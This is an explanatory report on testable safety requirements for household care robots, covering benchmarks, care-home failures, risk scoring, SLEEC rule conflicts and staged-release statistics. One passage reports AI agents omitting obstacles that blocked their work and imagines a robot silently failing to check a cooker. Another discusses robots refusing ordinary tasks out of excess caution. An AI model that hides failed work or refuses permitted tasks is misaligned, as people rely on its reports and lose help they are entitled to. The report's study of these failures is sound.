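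Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this kind of judgment on a larger scale. Its developers used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate risky situations, then compared models' answers with people's. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that the best combination of model and written rules agreed with people 84.3 percent of the time. Much of the benchmark consists of difficult cases, so a robot's error rate on household requests may be lower, but some of its errors could involve boiling water or a child.

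A second version of ASIMOV adds videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, which is closer to what a robot would face. In April 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 identified injury risks better than a general-purpose Gemini model, by 6 percent in written scenarios and 10 percent in videos. The improvement is encouraging, but a buyer would also need to know how many dangers the model missed and how often it raised a false alarm. After recognising a risk, a robot also has to stop or act in time.

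A robot must also report when it couldn't do a job. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than the previous one in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

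This finding concerns software agents, and household robots may use quite different models. Still, the same habit could be dangerous at home. Suppose a woman in bed asks her robot to check that the cooker is off, but a closed door keeps it out of the kitchen. If the robot comes back and wishes her good night without mentioning the door, she will assume the cooker is off. A pleasant voice would make this silent failure harder to suspect. The danger may not carry over to robots if developers make them confirm each result with a sensor reading, which is easier for a cooker than for many other jobs.

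### What better models could put right

Better models could prevent many of the failures of care robots. Hobbit mistook a fitness exercise for a call for help, and a model that interprets the whole scene should tell the two apart more easily. Pepper couldn't respond well to topics its developers hadn't foreseen, but a newer model can ask what the person meant. Figure's result supports this view, since the same hardware did far better after training on human behaviour.

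A capable mobile robot could also make bed alarms less dependent on how quickly a carer can arrive. In the earlier example, a carer needed 70 seconds to reach a resident who stood up after 40. A robot already in the bedroom could turn on the light and bring the walking frame within a few seconds. It could also see when a resident who seems to have left the bed is still lying in it without moving, and call for help. No company seems to have shown a robot doing this reliably at night with frail people, but each step looks feasible.

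Other failures have little to do with the model. Better software can't widen a toilet room, keep a worn brake from slipping or make a falling robot lighter. It also can't ensure that the person giving the orders has the right to decide.

A robot that works well could create a new risk if families visit less often because of it, much as some care homes with bed sensors gave up scheduled rounds. A daughter whose father's robot has worked well for six months may start to visit every second week instead of every week. That could be reasonable if he values his independence and the robot reliably calls her when something is wrong. But if the robot fails without alerting anyone, she could take twice as long to find out.

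## How can the lessons be turned into requirements that can be tested?

The lesson that staff should know when a sensor is off becomes testable once it specifies a fault, a person who must find out and a time limit. Two people watching the same robot should then agree on whether it passed. At least eight lessons from care robots can be written this way. Some of the tests are much stronger than others, and designing a robot to pass them nearly always makes it slower, more expensive or less helpful.

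Japan has already tried this with machines simpler than a household assistant. Kajitani (2025), in *ロボット介護機器の安全基準ガイドライン策定に関する研究開発*, reports on a project funded by the research agency AMED that covered wearable and non-wearable transfer aids and outdoor walking aids. The project aimed to help developers who are new to care and struggle to choose safety measures for each product. According to AMED's project summary (2024), the researchers analysed the risks, set safety requirements, worked on threshold values and test methods, and then drafted guidelines and proposals for standards. A household assistant would need the same work for far more tasks.

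### Eight requirements

The thresholds in the table are proposed starting values. "Direct" means the problem has already occurred with care robots in use. "Inference" means the requirement applies the finding to a kind of robot, or relies on a remedy, that nobody has tested in this way.

| Requirement | Field finding | Test | Cost in usefulness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce any loss of function | Bed sensors were off or unpaired while staff relied on them | Disable each sensor, the battery and the network in turn; a named person must find out within one minute | More alerts, some of them trivial | Direct |
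| Hold, then lower, a supported person after a fault | Failed lifts left people stranded | Cut the power at ten points in a lift with a weighted dummy; it may sink 2 cm at most, and one person must be able to lower it by hand within two minutes | Extra weight and cost | Direct for lifts, inference for robots with arms |
| Check suitability again after a change | A transfer aid no longer fitted under a new bed | Change the bed, the user's walking ability and the software; the robot must suspend the affected physical help until someone repeats the check | Hours or days without that help | Direct for people and rooms, inference for software |
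| Never leave a person mid-task | A carer left a resident in a lifting machine to answer a call bell | Interrupt a supported task 100 times with bells, requests and low-battery warnings; the robot must stay every time and pass on urgent calls | Someone else has to wait | Inference from a carer's mistake |
| Limit the attention the robot demands | Staff dismissed alarms as false and were late to reach a resident | Count false alarms, unrequested prompts and rescues for 30 days in real homes; allow two a day in total, and count missed events too | Fewer warnings, so possibly more missed events | Direct, though the limit of two is a guess |
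| Respect refusal, with stated exceptions | A resident nearly fell while avoiding a sensor mat | Actors refuse by word, gesture and pulling away; the robot must stop within a second, but keep supporting anyone who is leaning on it | Missed medicine, exercise or monitoring | Mostly ethical argument |
| Earn independence task by task | Hobbit could usually drive to a chosen place but rarely picked anything up | Record failures and human help separately for each task; end supervision only for tasks that meet a limit set beforehand | Early buyers get fewer functions | Direct for uneven reliability, inference for fewer injuries |
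| Report near misses to the maker and regulator | Fewer than a tenth of facilities told manufacturers about near misses | Stage 20 near misses in test homes; at least 18 must reach the manufacturer within a day and the regulator within a month | Less privacy, and time spent on reports | Direct for poor reporting, inference for prevention |

A test should ask users what each warning means, because a warning only helps if someone understands it. The Mitsubishi Research Institute's guide to using care robots safely describes a person who kept using a powered outdoor walking aid after a low-battery warning because nobody had explained the warning, and then lost the power assistance. In another case, a visiting carer switched off a bed sensor in a private home and forgot to switch it back on. The guide suggests leaving the sensor running during visits and silencing only its alerts.

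The guide recommends repeating the suitability check when someone comes back from hospital or their care plan changes. After a near miss, staff should repeat it for everyone who uses the device. The guide also warns that an accident can happen if someone doesn't know that a device has been updated or had its settings reset, and starts it as usual. For household robots, it seems sensible to repeat the check only for physical tasks that an update could affect. Otherwise, a robot that gets new software every few weeks would hardly ever be available. But this limit gives the manufacturer a reason to call every update minor, so an outside tester should sometimes check the manufacturer's judgment.

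Changes to the room are harder to notice. In one of the guide's cases, staff set up a portable toilet for the night with one leg on a sensor mat, and the resident nearly fell while moving onto the toilet. Neither the toilet nor the mat was faulty. A robot that tidies a bedroom could create the same hazard, so the test should include objects that the robot itself has moved.

The facility where a carer left a resident in a lifting machine had a written rule against doing so, but staff hadn't been told about it. Developers can build such a rule into a robot. The rule should forbid the robot from leaving a person who isn't in a stable position, but allow it to leave a task unfinished. For example, if a robot is steadying a man at the sink when his wife falls in the hall, it should call for help at once, get him seated and then go to her.

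A robot could also meet the limit on attention by never raising an alarm, so the test has to count missed events as well. The test for refusal is the weakest of the eight because its result depends on which exceptions people have agreed to. Engineers can't measure whether a daughter should have been allowed to approve an exception for her father.

### Risk assessment in a care home

The Mitsubishi Research Institute's guide sets out a method that care homes can use without an engineer. It assumes that the manufacturer has already assessed the product itself, so staff look at how they will use it. There are five basic steps:

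1. Decide what the device is for, whom it should help and who shouldn't use it.
2. Describe where and how staff will use it, both over a working day and over the device's whole life, from training to disposal.
3. List as many possible accidents and near misses as the group can think of.
4. Rate each one by how often it could happen and how badly it could hurt someone.
5. Reduce the risks that matter most.

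In the second step, the guide suggests considering times that differ from an ordinary day, such as family visits, the New Year holiday and the height of summer. Its sample list of problems includes a night worker calling in sick and being replaced by someone who doesn't know about one resident's special alarm setting. A family could do the same for a household robot by imagining a week when the usual visitor is away.

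The guide's fourth step uses a grid with four levels of frequency, from less than once a year to at least monthly, and four levels of harm, from a minor injury that needs no treatment to death. Staff rate the worst realistic outcome. If an alert fails and a resident falls, for example, they might assume a head injury that needs hospital care and happens less than once a year. The group decides which squares require action, and may change that decision after rating everything. This is practical for a care home, but it would be a poor rule for a manufacturer, which could change which squares require action until its robot passed.

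The guide puts changes to the surroundings ahead of new rules for staff as a way to reduce risks. For example, a timer that turns alerts on at nine every evening is better than telling staff to remember to do it. The guide adds four steps for homes that can manage them: rating the risks again after the changes, collecting near misses, using them to improve the measures, and repeating the whole assessment every year or two.

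Aichi Prefecture's *実証実験対象ロボット リスクアセスメントシート*, a form for robot trials, uses numbers instead of a grid. The risk score is:

severity × (exposure + probability + difficulty of avoidance)

Severity, exposure and probability each run from 1 to 4, and difficulty of avoidance from 1 to 3. A risk that scores 6 or less is negligible, one that scores 7 to 14 is acceptable under certain conditions, and one that scores 15 or more must be reduced.

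Suppose a frail woman leans on a robot's arm on the way to the toilet, and the arm could give way. A broken hip has a severity of 4, and exposure is 2 because she makes the trip a few times a night. If the probability is 2 and she cannot save herself, which rates a 3, the score is 4 × (2 + 2 + 3) = 28. Better engineering might cut the probability to 1, and a handrail could make the fall much easier to avoid, reducing the 3 to a 1, but the score would still be 4 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 16.

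On this sheet, no amount of reliability makes the robot acceptable for these trips. Falls would have to be less harmful, or the trips less frequent. This warning is useful, but the sheet leaves out what happens without the robot. If she would otherwise walk alone in the dark, a score of 16 might be an improvement. An assessment of a household robot should therefore score the same trip with and without it.

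### Rules with exceptions

Risk assessment identifies dangers, but a robot also needs precise instructions about what to do. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a way to write these instructions as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. In one example from *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed.

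*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of turning norms into rules that a robot's design can be checked against. Developers first list what the robot can sense and do. They then write the rules with lawyers, ethicists, users and others, check the rules for contradictions, build them into the robot and verify that its design obeys them. Each rule has a trigger and a response, usually with a time limit, and can have "unless" conditions. If several of these conditions apply, the last one listed takes priority.

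Here is a possible rule for a resident who gets up at night, along with a second rule about falls:

```
N1  when GetsUpAtNight then CallCarer within 1 minute
    unless choseToWalkAlone then not CallCarer within 10 minutes

N2  when PersonOnFloor then CallCarer within 2 minutes
```

The condition `choseToWalkAlone` refers to a plan that the resident agreed to in the daytime. Suppose a resident with such a plan gets up at 2:00 and falls at 2:03. N1 forbids a call until 2:10, while N2 requires one by 2:05, so the robot has to break one of the rules, even though each looks reasonable by itself.

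A checker finds such a conflict by comparing the time windows. If the fall happens s minutes after the resident gets up, the call must come between minutes s and s + 2. The ban covers minutes 0 to 10, so it blocks that whole window whenever s + 2 ≤ 10. Any fall in the first eight minutes therefore causes a conflict.

Cutting the ban to one minute would remove the conflict, but the robot could then report the walk after a minute, which defeats the purpose of the resident's plan. A better solution is to separate the two reasons for calling:

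```
N1  when GetsUpAtNight then ReportWalk within 1 minute
    unless choseToWalkAlone then not ReportWalk within 10 minutes

N2  when PersonOnFloor then ReportFall within 2 minutes
```

Now the robot can keep the walk private and still report a fall.

Calinescu and colleagues found similar problems in the rules for ALMI, a prototype that helps a person with mild impairments to cook and calls for help in an emergency. One rule temporarily banned the robot from calling emergency services if a person on the floor didn't agree to the call. If a smoke alarm then went off, another rule required a call within two minutes, but the ban could block it. The researchers shortened the ban to one minute. This fixes the contradiction, but a person who refuses help is then protected from an unwanted call for only a minute.

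ALMI's rule about falls had a more dangerous flaw. It required the person's consent, so the robot would never have called for help when someone was unresponsive. The researchers limited the ban on calling without consent to people who respond. To follow the new rule, the robot also has to be able to check for a response, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

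A robot can also have good rules and a design that breaks them. In one ALMI example, the engineers' model let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall. The checking software produced a timeline in which the call for help came after the four-minute limit. Checking a model in this way can reveal such a flaw before the robot is used in someone's home.

### How researchers have evaluated the rules

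*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI and a robot that helps people dress. They reviewed the rules by hand, and then software searched the rules for problems in less than a minute per system.

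The software found 20 conflicts, each involving two or three rules and arising only in narrow circumstances. Such conflicts are easy for a human reviewer to miss. It also found 38 gaps, where the rules failed to prevent something the writers had said they wanted to prevent. Another six reported gaps were false alarms.

These results show that the checks find real mistakes in rules that people have already reviewed. They are weaker evidence that outsiders could use the method, because all eight rule writers also co-wrote the paper, though they hadn't developed the software. None of them took part as a care worker or a resident. The software finds a gap only if someone has listed the concern, so it will miss a problem such as a toilet standing on a sensor mat if nobody thinks of it.

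In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues tested whether a robot can follow such rules while it works. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. A separate program monitors the robot and steers it back within the rules. The program enforced the rules with negligible delay in simulation and on a real robot.

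The result is useful because developers can change a rule without rebuilding the rest of the software, but it doesn't show that the rules are good for patients. One rule has the robot encourage a patient who does too few repetitions, then ask how they are, and alert a nurse if the exercise has caused a physical problem. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. Someone with chest pain therefore depends on software outside the rules, and that software needs its own tests.

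Their version of the language also lets a rule set a deadline and a fallback. For example, a rule could require the robot to call the emergency number if it can't reach a carer within two minutes. This would suit private homes, where the first person the robot calls may be asleep or on a train.

### How many safe contacts are enough?

Even a robot with excellent rules can hurt someone, so the manufacturer also has to estimate how often this happens. The rule applied earlier to Hobbit's days of use also works for contacts. If N contacts cause no injuries, the upper limit on the injury rate is about 3 ÷ N. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05, where p is the chance that a contact causes an injury and (1 − p)^N is the chance that N contacts cause none. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one contact in a million causes an injury, a manufacturer needs 3 million contacts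 without one. At 20 contacts a day in each home, that takes 1,500 days (about four years) in 100 homes, or 15 days in 10,000 homes.

A short test in many homes can injure far more people than a longer test in fewer homes. Suppose the robot's true injury rate is one in 100,000 contacts, and the company needs a week to learn of the first injury and stop the robots. In 100 homes, the first injury comes after about 50 days on average, and a second one during that week is unlikely. In 10,000 homes, the first comes after about half a day, and about 14 more people are injured before the robots stop.

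Staged release combines the advantages of both. The company starts with a few homes and expands only if nobody has been injured.

| Stage | Homes | Days | Total contacts by the end | Upper limit if nobody is injured | Injuries per week if the true rate is 10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 100,000 | 30 per million | 0.14 |
| Second | 1,000 | 50 | 1.1 million | 2.7 per million | 1.4 |
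| Third | 10,000 | 10 | 3.1 million | Just under 1 per million | 14 |

The whole process takes 110 days instead of four years. A robot that injures 10 people per million contacts has about a 37 percent chance of completing the first stage without an injury, but almost no chance of completing the second without one. The company would therefore very probably discover the problem before the robot reached 10,000 homes.

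This calculation makes several generous assumptions, including that the robot stays the same. If new software changes how the arm moves, the count should start again. With an update every two weeks, 100 homes would provide only 28,000 contacts per version, enough to show a rate below about one in 9,000. Even 10,000 homes would fall slightly short of 3 million contacts. A manufacturer could keep using more of its evidence after an update if it limited the arm's force and speed in a separate system that updates don't change.

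The calculation also treats all users alike. If one home in 20 has a frail resident, 10,000 homes include 500 frail residents, and collecting 3 million contacts with them takes 300 days. A robot could therefore pass the 15-day test mainly because healthy adults can step out of its way. The company should count frail users separately and let them join at a later stage, unless the robot is meant only for them.

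Some injuries will also go unreported, especially small bruises and skin tears. Contacts in the same home aren't independent, since a robot that catches on a doorstep will probably catch on it again. Both problems make the true upper limit higher than 3 ÷ N. A single injury also raises the limit by changing the 3 to about 4.7, so the company needs 4.7 million contacts to support the same claim.

A rate of one injury per million contacts would mean about 73 injuries a year across 10,000 homes with 20 contacts a day each. That might be acceptable for bruises if the robots also prevent many falls, but not for broken hips. A company should therefore set separate limits for minor and serious injuries before the first stage begins.

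Testers can use dummies to answer some questions without putting anyone at risk. By the same formula, 300 power cuts without a drop show that the robot drops the dummy in fewer than 1 percent of power cuts. That wouldn't be enough by itself, but power cuts during a lift should be rare. If one lift in 100,000 loses power and fewer than 1 percent of those power cuts cause a drop, a power cut will make the robot drop someone in fewer than one lift in 10 million.

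### A safety case for each task

Before each stage, the company should have to explain why the robot is ready. Engineers call this explanation a safety case. In it, the company makes a specific safety claim and gives the evidence and assumptions behind it. The company should also state in advance what would make it withdraw the claim.

A company might claim that its robot can hand a cup to a person sitting in a chair without supervision. The evidence would include measured contact forces, tests in which people grab the robot's arm, and the robot's record in homes where it was supervised. The main assumption is that the person stays seated. The company could agree to restore supervision after any injury that needs treatment, or after two near misses with the same cause.

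This case would not cover handing a cup to someone who is standing, let alone helping them walk. Each task needs its own claim, although the evidence can overlap. A robot might therefore be allowed to fold laundry unsupervised from the first day, hand over cups under supervision for a few months, and never lift anyone.

Care homes already do something similar with sensors. In an example from the Mitsubishi Research Institute's guide, staff keep making their usual night rounds after getting a monitoring device. Three months later, they decide which residents need fewer rounds. A family could likewise continue its daily phone calls for the first few months with a robot.

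A company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety case, because every extra month of supervision costs it money. An independent assessor could check the evidence and compare near misses across companies. This would slow releases and might favour large manufacturers that can afford the paperwork. Requiring outside assessment only for tasks that could seriously injure someone can keep the burden proportionate.

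### Would strict rules make the robots useless?

A robot that asks permission for everything, stops at every touch and refuses unfamiliar tasks may go unused. It could also make a home more dangerous. If it refuses to fetch a pan from a high shelf, an 85-year-old may climb on a chair to get it. Requirements can also conflict. Asking before each of 20 daily contacts would let the person refuse any of them, but it would far exceed a limit of two unrequested prompts a day.

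Developers can avoid much of this by making the rules depend on the possible harm. A robot needs no permission to pick up a sock when nobody is near. For routine contact, the user could agree once to a type of help and still stop it at any moment. Developers can also test for excessive caution. Calinescu and colleagues check whether the rules still allow the robot to do its main jobs, which is how they found that ALMI would ignore an unconscious person.

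The objection remains strong for physical support. A robot that must hold someone safely after any single fault will be heavier and more expensive, so some people who could have benefited won't get one. The harm from waiting for a safer robot depends on what other help a person has. It is small for someone with a carer in the next room, but may be great for someone who struggles to the toilet alone every night. Trials should therefore compare the robot with the help that people actually have, and record what users do after the robot refuses a request.

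Sometimes the requirements will show that a product shouldn't exist yet. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling such a project as a good outcome. A company that has spent years on a robot is unlikely to agree, which is another reason to set the limits before testing starts.

### Can written rules cover a home?

No list of rules can anticipate everything that happens in a home. Calinescu and colleagues accept this, citing Alan Turing's argument that nobody could write rules for every conceivable situation. The 38 gaps that Feng and colleagues found support the point, especially since the systems they studied had much narrower jobs than a household assistant. People also want different things from a robot. One woman may want it to wake her daughter whenever she gets dizzy, while another would find this humiliating.

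Rules can set limits without listing every task. A cap on the arm's force applies whether the robot is holding a mug or an object that nobody foresaw. A general rule can also cover unfamiliar situations, for instance by requiring the robot to keep its arm away from people and ask for help when it has no approved way to do a physical task. With this default, a robot that has no rule for lifting someone will usually wait for help instead of improvising. Waiting isn't always safe, because someone who is already falling needs help immediately.

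Rules also depend on what the robot can detect. A logical check of the rules won't reveal that a camera misses some falls, or that `choseToWalkAlone` is out of date because the resident has since become confused. The robot still has to pass tests with blankets, poor light and people who behave unpredictably, and someone has to review the resident's plan.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into a form that standard reasoning software can process, similarly concedes that the whole system still needs an ethical review. Written rules are most useful for known dangers. A robot that announces its faults and never abandons a person halfway through a transfer could still fail in new ways, but it would avoid some of the failures that care homes have already recorded.
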